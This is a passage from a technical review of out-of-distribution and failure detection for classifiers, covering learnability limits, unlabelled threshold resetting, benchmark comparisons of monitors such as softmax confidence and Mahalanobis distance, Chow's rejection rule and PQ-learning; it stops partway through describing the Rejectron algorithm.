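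A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in supervised learning but not in OOD detection. The narrow-gap domains have a VC dimension of 1, yet no algorithm can learn to detect their unfamiliar points.

### Accepting everything near a training example

The simplest successful algorithm in the table accepts an input if it lies within distance τ of at least one training example. Unfamiliar inputs are always further than τ from every training example, so the algorithm never accepts them. It makes errors only by rejecting familiar inputs that have no training example within that distance.

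Garov and Chaudhuri calculate how many examples it needs.

1. They divide the region that contains the familiar inputs into M small cubes, each with a diagonal of length τ. In n dimensions, the side of each cube is τ/√n.
2. If a cube contains a training example, every other point in that cube is within τ of it, so the algorithm accepts the whole cube.
3. They ignore cubes whose share of the familiar inputs is less than ε/M. All of these cubes together hold less than ε of the familiar inputs.
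4. The chance that N examples all miss any one of the other cubes is at most exp(−εN/M). The chance that they miss at least one such cube is therefore at most M × exp(−εN/M).
5. If N = (M/ε) × ln(M/ε), this chance is at most ε.

The number of cubes grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Take a cube with sides of length 1, divided into cells 0.1 wide, and let ε be 0.05.

| Dimensions | Cells | Examples that guarantee success |
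|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | About 1,100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | About 29 million |
| 100 | 10^100 | About 5 × 10^103 |

Five dimensions might be practical with a simulator, but a hundred are hopeless, and even a small image has thousands. The growth is also faster than the table shows, because a cell 0.1 wide has a diagonal of 0.1 in one dimension but 1 in a hundred. Keeping τ at 0.1 in a hundred dimensions would require cells 0.01 wide, and there would be 10^200 of them.

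These numbers of examples are enough for any distribution in the cube, so a particular distribution may need far fewer, because cells that contain no familiar inputs need none. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are related and the objects in view have a limited variety of shapes. If familiar inputs with a hundred coordinates lay close to a smooth five-dimensional surface, the number of occupied cells would be much closer to the five-dimensional count. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about supervised learning, where guarantees that must hold for every distribution may be too pessimistic for data near such a surface.

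The developers must also supply the algorithm with τ. If they set it too high, the detector accepts unfamiliar inputs. If they set it too low, the detector rejects familiar inputs until the developers collect more data. The training data don't indicate the right value, because they contain no unfamiliar inputs to measure the distance to.

Many practical detectors also use distance, but they measure it between a network's internal representations instead of between pixels. This reduces the number of dimensions and can move different kinds of object further apart. It can also make unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones if the network has learned to ignore the feature that distinguishes them. For example, a network trained only to tell cars from lorries may give a bus and a lorry almost the same representation.

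### Resetting a threshold without labels

The algorithms considered so far learn before use. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a detector might do better if it also received a batch of unlabelled inputs from use, from which it could estimate α. In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the independent researcher Balachandran (2026) proves a limit on how much such data can help.

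Developers set the detector's threshold on training data so that the false-alarm rate is, say, 10%. In Balachandran's tests, that rate rose to 19.4% on later data because the familiar inputs had changed. Developers would like to correct the threshold using the new inputs without having to label them.

Consider 1,000 new inputs, of which 145 score above the old threshold instead of the expected 100. There are two possible explanations.

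- All 1,000 inputs are familiar, and familiar inputs now get high scores more often.
- Familiar inputs have not changed, and 50 of the 1,000 are unfamiliar. The 950 familiar inputs produce 95 high scores, and the unfamiliar ones produce the other 50.

If the unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution of scores as the high-scoring familiar ones, the data look identical in both cases, so a procedure without labels must set the same new threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% in the first case, it can reject only 100 of the 145 high-scoring inputs. In the second case it rejects the same fraction of the unfamiliar inputs, 69%. A person with labels could set a threshold that catches all of them.

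For a false-alarm limit f, the largest share of unfamiliar inputs that the procedure can be sure to catch is

f / (α + f(1 − α))

When f is 10%, this limit is 92% if 1% of the inputs are unfamiliar, 69% if 5% are, and 53% if 10% are. The limit applies to the worst case, where unfamiliar inputs score exactly like the highest-scoring familiar ones. If they score higher, a detector can catch more of them.

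Balachandran also proposes a way to reset the threshold that controls false alarms. The method estimates an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs, then caps the total number of alarms. For example, if at most 20% of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, at least 800 are familiar, so allowing no more than 80 alarms keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, even if every alarm is false.

Balachandran tested the method on stored image, text and document features. In the 1,695 test runs where the data had drifted noticeably and at most 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar, the average false-alarm rate was 4.2%. The method typically caught about two thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set with labels. That is close to the 69% limit, but he warns against concluding that the method is nearly optimal, because the unfamiliar inputs in these tests were easier to recognize than those in the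 worst case.

The guarantee also requires the estimated upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs to be at least as high as the true share. Drift raises the estimate, which is safe, but unfamiliar inputs that look ordinary lower it. The guarantee holds if drift raises the estimate at least as much as these inputs lower it, which nobody can check without labels. Developers can instead set the limit themselves, but then the guarantee fails if the true share exceeds it.

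Some detectors also add new inputs to their stored examples based on their own decisions. Balachandran shows how this can fail when unfamiliar inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. Between bursts, a detector that always stores the most suspicious inputs as unfamiliar will store familiar ones by mistake. Similar familiar inputs then look more suspicious, so the detector stores more of them as unfamiliar.

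If ρ is the share of stored "unfamiliar" examples that are in fact familiar, the same share among new additions was about 0.05 + 0.945ρ. The store stops getting worse when the two shares are equal, at ρ = 0.05/0.055, or about 91%. In the tests ρ exceeded 90%, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, the fall was 0.114. The remedy was to judge new additions only against a fixed set of familiar examples.

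### From the theorems to practice

These theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every domain in a set, so one domain where the guarantee fails is enough to make a problem unlearnable. They do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular task, and nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that average-case results might explain why detectors often work in practice, but they have not proved any such results.

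Many benchmarks probably satisfy the favourable conditions. One common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the familiar images and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the unfamiliar ones. The two differ in content and style, so a distance τ between them is plausible. Fang and colleagues call such cases far-OOD. If the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, the supports may lie close together or overlap. Fang and colleagues call these cases near-OOD and describe the theory of when detection is feasible there as an open question. The smoothness results of Garov and Chaudhuri answer part of it, but only if developers know how smooth the densities are.

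A detector's good score at telling photographs from images of digits is weak evidence that it will work on a car or an aircraft, because unfamiliar inputs there often develop gradually from familiar ones, with no gap between them, as when fog thickens over a runway.

Developers can also collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train the detector to reject them. Fang and colleagues report that detectors trained this way perform much better, but they leave the approach out of their theory because developers may not have such examples. In the narrow-gap problem, a single labelled example of y would be enough, but it would not help detect a different unfamiliar point. The benefit depends on whether the inputs encountered in use resemble those the developers collected.

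The theorems also count every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. This is reasonable for novel classes, but under covariate shift the model may still be right, as the runway network was on most of the foggy images that its OOD detector rejected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar input should depend on how hard it is to classify. The detector would then have to predict when the model is wrong, rather than only detect novelty.

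## Image classifiers: detecting novelty compared with detecting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not those inputs are unfamiliar. Most research on monitors for image classifiers has instead measured how well the monitors detect unfamiliar images, on the assumption that the model fails on those and succeeds on the rest. Image classifiers are good for testing this assumption because labelled photographs are plentiful, so researchers can count the errors a monitor catches and the correct answers it discards.

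### The case for detecting errors

Guérin and colleagues write the right answer for an input x as Ω(x) and the model's answer as f(x). The model's scope, or competence region, is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect failure detector would accept exactly the inputs in D_f, whereas a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would accept exactly the inputs from the training distribution.

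These two ideal monitors disagree in two situations. If the model correctly handles an unfamiliar input, the OOD detector rejects a good answer, which makes the system available less often. If the model gets a familiar input wrong, the OOD detector accepts the error, which makes the system less safe. When the unfamiliar images all belong to novel classes, the OOD detector never rejects a good answer, but it still accepts errors on familiar images.

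The training distribution has no clear boundary, which is another problem for OOD detectors. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, a new image is almost never a weighted average of training images. If only such averages counted as familiar, even ordinary test photographs would be unfamiliar. Researchers usually avoid the problem by declaring one collection of images familiar and another unfamiliar. Asking people to identify the unfamiliar images doesn't solve it either, since the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Scoring a monitor on errors doesn't require deciding which images are unfamiliar, because researchers can run the classifier on labelled images and compare its answers with the labels.

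### A worked example with brightened photographs

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by several factors and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a common type of image network. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, but only 55.2% of the photographs brightened by a factor of 3.

Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 original photographs and a copy of each brightened by a factor of 3. The network makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened copies. A perfect OOD detector that treats the brightened copies as unfamiliar rejects all of them. It catches 4,480 of the 5,110 total errors, or 88%, but it also rejects 5,520 correct answers and misses all 630 errors on the originals.

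The same calculation for the other factors gives the following results.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 8,040 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 5,520 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 3,790 |

These results also depend on how common the unfamiliar images are. If a share s of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the network's error rates are e_in on familiar inputs and e_out on unfamiliar ones, a perfect OOD detector has an error recall of

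s × e_out / (s × e_out + (1 − s) × e_in)

Its precision is e_out. With equal numbers of both kinds, as above, the recall is 88%. If only 1% of the images are brightened by a factor of 3, the recall falls below 7%, because nearly all the errors now occur on ordinary photographs. If that 1% came from novel classes instead, where e_out is 1, the recall would still be only 14%. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar images therefore gains little from detecting them perfectly, unless errors on those images are much more harmful than other errors.

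### Twenty-seven test sets and six monitors

The full experiment used three collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Guérin and colleagues paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained novel classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 combinations.

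The first experiment used a simulated perfect OOD detector, based on the known source of each image. On the 18 combinations with novel classes, its median recall for errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for covariate shifts and adversarial images. Precision was always 1 for novel classes but considerably lower for the other two types, because the networks still classified many of those images correctly.

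They then compared six real monitors, four based on the network's final scores and two on its internal values. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors. For each class, one monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box that contains the internal values of the training images. It rejects any image whose values fall outside the boxes. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

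One weakness of the comparison is that five of the six monitors used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers for the test data, which a developer would not have in service. The sixth monitor, Outside-the-Box, needs no threshold.

Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving out misclassified training images is an easy way to improve Outside-the-Box. These images often have unusual internal values, which stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of the method from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68.

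### Scoring the classifier and the monitor together

The monitors in these studies start from a few simple quantities. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest monitor rejects an image when the largest of these numbers, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. Other monitors use the largest logit instead. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal values are from the average for the nearest class, scaled by how much those values vary in each direction across the training images.

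An image's highest softmax probability and its largest logit can rank images differently. Suppose a network with two classes gives one image logits of 10 and 9, and another logits of 3 and −3. The highest softmax probability is 0.73 for the first image and 0.998 for the second, but the first has the larger logit. Softmax depends on how clearly one class beats the other, which affects the risk of a wrong label. The largest logit depends more on how strongly the image matches any class at all.

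*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that separate research communities were testing monitors for image classifiers in incompatible ways. Out-of-distribution (OOD) researchers tested only whether monitors detected novel classes, and their scoring rewarded monitors for accepting familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Other researchers tested almost entirely on familiar images. Some monitors also change how the classifier is trained, so an AUROC comparison scores them on different sets of errors.

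Jaeger and colleagues recommend a measure called AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

For example, suppose a classifier labels five images and the monitor ranks them from most to least trustworthy. In that order, the answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the monitor accepts one image, then two, and so on, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, for an average of 0.197. If a different training method produces a classifier whose only error is the third answer, the average improves to 0.157, but the AUROC worsens from 0.83 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The second system lets fewer errors through even though its monitor is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

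Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this with ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a softmax monitor that averages 50 runs of the classifier, each with random parts switched off. But training the classifier with parts randomly switched off also made it more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the softmax system had the better AURC, 0.067 compared with 0.073.

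The FD-Shifts benchmark covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. It tests monitors on ordinary images, corrupted images, novel classes, and new varieties of known classes, such as a kind of ape absent from the training data. None of the more elaborate methods beat the softmax monitors across this whole range.

A vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, shows the pattern on CIFAR-100. AURC is given in thousandths. To test the network on new varieties, the researchers trained it on broader classes and left out one kind of object from each.

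| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Novel classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Novel classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three novel-class tests and worse on everything else. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods are useful mainly for novel classes that look very different from the training images. The CIFAR-10 result is somewhat more favourable to OOD methods than that conclusion, since CIFAR-10 photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100. The researchers removed familiar images that the classifier got wrong from the novel-class tests, so those rows measure only how well each method separates novel images from correctly classified familiar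 ones.

They also found that rounding can make the softmax monitor look worse than it is. A confident network may give thousands of images probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, computing the probabilities with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones raised the monitor's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Earlier comparisons that used 32-bit numbers may therefore have underestimated the softmax monitor, the simplest method.

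### Correct answers discarded with the novel objects

A detector can also appear to recognize novel objects when it is responding to something else, such as a different style of photograph. To separate the two, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 classes. They took the images from the larger ImageNet collection to keep the style much the same, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. An earlier test set, for example, had counted "pastry dough" as novel although "dough" was a training class.

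"ImageNet-OOD: Deciphering Modern Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms" tested nine detectors on 13 networks. On an older test set, ViM, which combines logits with internal values, beat the maximum softmax probability by 4.3 percentage points of AUROC at finding novel classes. On ImageNet-OOD, that advantage disappeared, and no method was ahead by as much as one point. The maximum softmax probability was the best at finding errors on every test.

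The results for the largest logit help explain why improving novelty detection can make error detection worse. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for each pair of image types.

| Pair of image types | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Novel and correctly classified familiar images | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Novel and misclassified familiar images | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Misclassified and correctly classified familiar images | 86.4 | 77.7 |

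The largest logit was no better at separating novel objects from correctly classified images. Its small overall gain at novelty detection came from assigning higher confidence to misclassified familiar images. This improves the result on an OOD benchmark, but in deployment it would let more errors through.

Yang and colleagues also counted how many correctly classified images each detector would discard with its threshold set to reject 75% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD.

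| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Drawings, toys and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Largest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

If a system received 100 novel images along with 10,000 ordinary ones that it classified correctly, even the softmax monitor would reject about 75 of the novel images and 1,800 of the correct answers. On corrupted photographs, every detector rejected more than half of the correct answers.

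Some detectors responded strongly to changes that did not affect the classification. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. The detector ViM had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images, but it scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

A network with random weights has not learned any distribution, so a novelty detector applied to it should do no better than chance. In tests on such networks, however, detectors tended to rate blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy images as familiar. Part of a detector's score can therefore come from the image's texture and the network's structure rather than from anything the network has learned.

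### Distance and uncertainty as substitutes for novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring formulas will not solve these problems. Methods based on the network's internal values measure whether an image produces unusual ones, while methods based on logits measure whether the network is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither establishes whether the image came from a different distribution.

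In one demonstration, a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced almost the same internal values. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information about novelty the internal values contain. For each test, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel images, whereas an ordinary OOD detector would not have the novel ones. When the novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network they tested fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so they go too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses these values.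 Existing detectors, however, did worse than the linear classifier.

Much of the remaining loss came from irrelevant values inside the network. When the researchers used knowledge of the novel images to select the most informative directions among these values, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one novel set made detection worse on others, so developers can't make this selection in advance if they don't know what novel images the system will encounter in service.

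With logits, the problem is that a network's uncertainty doesn't reliably separate novel images from familiar ones. Many familiar photographs contain several objects, so uncertainty about which one to name is justified. Some novel images, such as close-ups of striped patterns, produce no more uncertainty than ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, logit-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

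It may be sensible for a failure detector to reject a photograph with several plausible labels, because the chosen label is more likely to be wrong. Accepting a novel image with high confidence is a failure whether the goal is to detect novelty or errors. Confidence is therefore better suited to detecting errors than novelty, but it has a serious weakness because it misses errors the network makes with high confidence.

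Several common remedies did not close the gap. Combining distances with logits helped only on some datasets and networks. Training the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images improved detection on most novel-class tests, but it reduced accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10% because the network also became uncertain about images it could otherwise have classified.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

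A more accurate model of the training distribution can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are numbers drawn from normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar numbers exactly assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Ranking inputs by this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it a poor description of the data, but larger numbers then get lower likelihoods, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. Without examples of unfamiliar inputs, developers would not know which way to move the mean.

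For mild covariate shifts, Li and colleagues would usually prefer a model that stays accurate over a monitor that blocks its output. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants its existing classifier to keep working, not just to report that the images have changed.

### Ink marks and the invisible gorilla

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found cases where unfamiliar images became harder to detect as they looked less like the training images, the opposite of what researchers often assume. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In later experiments, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembled whatever they were watching.

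The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs with these objects. One detector, the Mahalanobis distance, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although most of the lesions were reddish and black looks less like them.

The researchers tested 40 detection methods. To check whether colour caused the difference, they digitally recoloured the charts and found a similar pattern. They also trained classifiers to recognize enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares as unfamiliar objects. When the heart was bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect.

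This appears to be partly because the network's internal values already vary a lot with colour. Methods such as the Mahalanobis distance give less weight to directions in which the training images vary widely, so they can discount a large change in colour. On the skin photographs, methods based on internal values lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour did not match the lesion, compared with 1.5 points for methods based on confidence.

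Despite their smaller loss, the confidence methods were worse at detecting colour charts that didn't match the lesion. The best of them reached an AUROC of 76.5%, compared with 95.5% for the best method based on internal values. Both figures use the best-performing settings for each method, which developers could not have identified without test images of the same kind.

The study mainly scores novelty detection, but missed images matter because ink also made the classifier less accurate, by about 20 percentage points for purple and about 9 for black. Across ink colours, ease of detection correlated only weakly (0.39) with loss of accuracy. A detector's score on one ink colour is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it will work on another, or to where the classifier fails.

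Randomly varying the colours during training did not reliably help. Removing the five internal directions that responded most to the charts' colour reduced the difference for several detectors when the researchers tested them on ink. But developers can only do this if they know that colour is a problem and have examples of it.

### Benchmarks since 2025

In newer benchmarks, simple confidence scores still tend to do best at finding ordinary errors, but no single score is consistently best at detecting novelty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four image collections. They used a separate image-and-text model to measure how far each unfamiliar set was from the training images, then grouped the sets as near, middle or far. They tested error detection on familiar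 images separately from novelty detection.

Scores based on the softmax probabilities were the best at finding errors on familiar images, for both conventional networks and vision transformers. The best novelty detectors depended on the type of network and how far the images were from the training data. For conventional networks, scores based on logits did well in the near group, while scores based on the geometry of the internal values became more competitive further away. For vision transformers, the strongest methods often reconstructed an image's internal representation from the main directions in the training data and measured how much was lost.

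Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly and evenly the network groups its training classes, and needs no unfamiliar images. They trained it on one type of conventional network, applied it to another, and obtained a shortlist of about eight scores for each model. They judged each shortlist by its regret, the difference in performance between its best score and the best of all 22.

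| Choice of detector | Regret, near | Regret, middle | Regret, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same length | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Best single score, used everywhere | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist reduced regret by 55% to 80% compared with the best single score. But a random shortlist also did much better than the single score, so a good part of the reduction comes from picking the best of eight after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose one detector from the shortlist without knowing the results. On vision transformers and networks trained on ImageNet, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one.

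Most of these benchmarks use small images from a limited set of well-known datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not measure how much computing time each detector needs. They cite medical studies with the same split. In one, no method beat softmax across all sources of failure, while in another, methods based on internal values were best at detecting unfamiliar medical images.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

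Chemists faced a similar choice with models that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. They call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. In *Efficiency of Different Measures for Defining the Applicability Domain of Classification Models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) used six kinds of classifier and ten datasets to compare novelty measures, which flag unusual molecules without using the classifier, with measures of the classifier's own confidence. The classifier's estimated class probabilities consistently separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones best. As with image classifiers, unusual inputs and likely errors were not the same, although a model that chooses between two properties of a molecule does not face novel classes as an image classifier does.

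### Replies to the case for failure detection

A classifier is always wrong about objects from novel classes, so rejecting them never discards a correct answer. If a car's classifier has no label for a fallen tree, a monitor that recognizes the tree as unfamiliar may catch an error that a confidence score would miss. This is a good reason to include a novelty method in a monitor, but not to judge the monitor only by how well it detects novelty. Guérin and colleagues distinguish a monitor's method from the test used to evaluate it. They recommend including novel images when testing for errors, so the test would count the confident mistakes that a novelty method catches. Novelty detection also has a use apart from catching errors. Yang and colleagues note that a system that keeps learning needs to find new kinds of object so that developers can collect and label examples.

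Labelled failures are also scarce. A classifier that has learned its training images almost perfectly makes few errors on them, which leaves little to train a monitor on. Guérin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting their monitors to the classifier's own training images, so they don't need to collect failures separately. Developers still need labelled errors to test such a monitor, and those tests cover only the conditions in the labelled data. If nobody has photographed the factory's welds through a dirty lens, the developers can't count the errors that a dirty lens causes. They can still check, without labelling new photographs, whether they differ from the old ones. That check may be the only early warning available, even if it produces false alarms.

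Another objection is that a failure detector is specific to one model. If developers retrain the classifier, its competence region changes, and a previously accurate detector may accept new errors or reject answers that are now correct. A detector that measures only brightness and edges can stay in place as long as the training data remain the same. However, most OOD detectors in these benchmarks also use the network's logits or internal values, so developers would have to rebuild them too. Testing a new failure detector on errors takes relatively little work, since developers only need to run the new classifier on the same labelled images. Keeping the old detector avoids that work but doesn't show what the new classifier gets wrong.

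The definition of scope is hardest to defend when a model is right by luck. At a brightness factor of 4, the network in the worked example still classified 37.9% of the photographs correctly. Under the definition, a perfect monitor would accept those 3,790 answers out of 10,000 and reject the rest. But some of the photographs may be so washed out that they no longer show what the object is, and no monitor could tell which guesses about them were correct. If malignant and benign skin lesions were equally common, a classifier that had to choose between the two would be right about half the time even if ink covered the lesion. A doctor would want the system to refuse all such photographs, including the ones it happened to get right.

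A monitor tested on errors still scores worse if it accepts these photographs, because it can't accept the answers that are right by chance without also accepting many wrong ones. A practical failure detector therefore has to estimate the probability that an answer is right and reject the answer if that probability falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal.

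## Guarantees for rejecting likely errors

A failure detector's threshold follows from how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. The probability that an answer is right is harder to estimate, because a model's confidence becomes less reliable when the inputs change. Theorists have proved that some monitors keep errors rare even then, but they need unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, and many evaluate a whole batch at once.

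### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of 0.1 and a correct answer has no loss. If an answer is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore reject the answer when 1 − p is greater than 0.1, so when p is below 0.9. If a rejection has a loss of c, the threshold for p is 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) identifies Chow's 1957 work on character recognition as the origin of research on classifiers that may decline to answer.

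The rule works only if p is accurate for the inputs the system now receives. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the familiar images to which it gives a confidence of 0.95, but on only 70% of the images from a new camera that receive the same confidence. A monitor that still relies on the old probabilities will accept all these answers from the new camera, with an average loss of 0.3, three times the loss from rejecting them.

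A classifier's average confidence can differ substantially from its true accuracy on unfamiliar images, even after the confidence has been adjusted to fit familiar ones. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) measured this gap. It was 8.5 percentage points on average for artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, and 22 to 30 points for new varieties of known classes.

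*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proposes rejection rules based on likelihood ratios. In experiments, the rules beat earlier methods on image and language tasks with covariate shift, but this doesn't guarantee the same advantage after a different change in the inputs.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a weld-inspection model was trained only on steel welds, and the factory starts welding aluminium too. Of 1,000 new photographs, 200 show aluminium welds, and the model labels all 200 "sound". Those welds could all be sound or all be defective, and the photographs and the model would be identical in either case.

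A monitor that receives only the photographs and the model has to treat the two worlds alike. With the costs above, its options are:

- accept the aluminium welds, at a cost of 0 in the first world and 200 in the second
- reject them, at a cost of 20 in both

Chow's rule can't be used to choose between these options, because p is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. More unlabelled photographs or access to the network's internal values would not help. The monitor may be able to detect that aluminium is new, but not whether the model is wrong about it. Likely failure is therefore no easier to detect than novelty here, and the cautious choice is to reject any input for which the training data don't determine the answer.

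### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this obstacle. Even someone who knows the exact labeled training distribution and the distribution of the new inputs can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs without further assumptions. These assumptions must be strong enough to determine the inputs' correct labels, or the probabilities of those labels.

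The obstacle remains even if every new input resembles the training data. Suppose a clinic's model labels patients with a cough as ill and everyone else as healthy. Half the patients in the training data are ill. A cough is present in 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so the model mislabels 20% of them overall. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 60% to 84%.

- If a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as before, this is covariate shift, and the error rate rises to 23%.
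- If 90% of patients are now ill, but ill and healthy patients cough as often as before, the error rate falls to 12%. Researchers call this label shift.

The clinic sees the same coughs in both cases. To estimate the model's accuracy, it has to know why there are more of them.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a classifier's error rate on new data, called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its labelled validation images wrong. The method finds the confidence level below which 10% of those images fall. If 25% of the new images fall below that level, the method estimates that the classifier's error rate on the new images is 25%.

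With its better-performing score, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photographs. On new varieties of known classes, the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, which was still lower than the error of the other methods tested.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes such methods for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, and adds a second, more general model as a guide. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how the model's input features are produced. In controlled tests, accounting for both kinds of change usually improved the estimates, which fits the clinic example. But an estimate that 75% of answers are right doesn't show which ones are wrong.

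### Refusing inputs that the training data leave undecided

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ-learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, it must satisfy

(share of inputs from P that it rejects) + (share of inputs from Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε

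The definition limits rejections on P because no learner can limit them on Q in general. If Q contains nothing like the training data, the learner may have to reject all of it. The definition must limit rejections as well as errors because, as *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out, a learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

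1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled examples.
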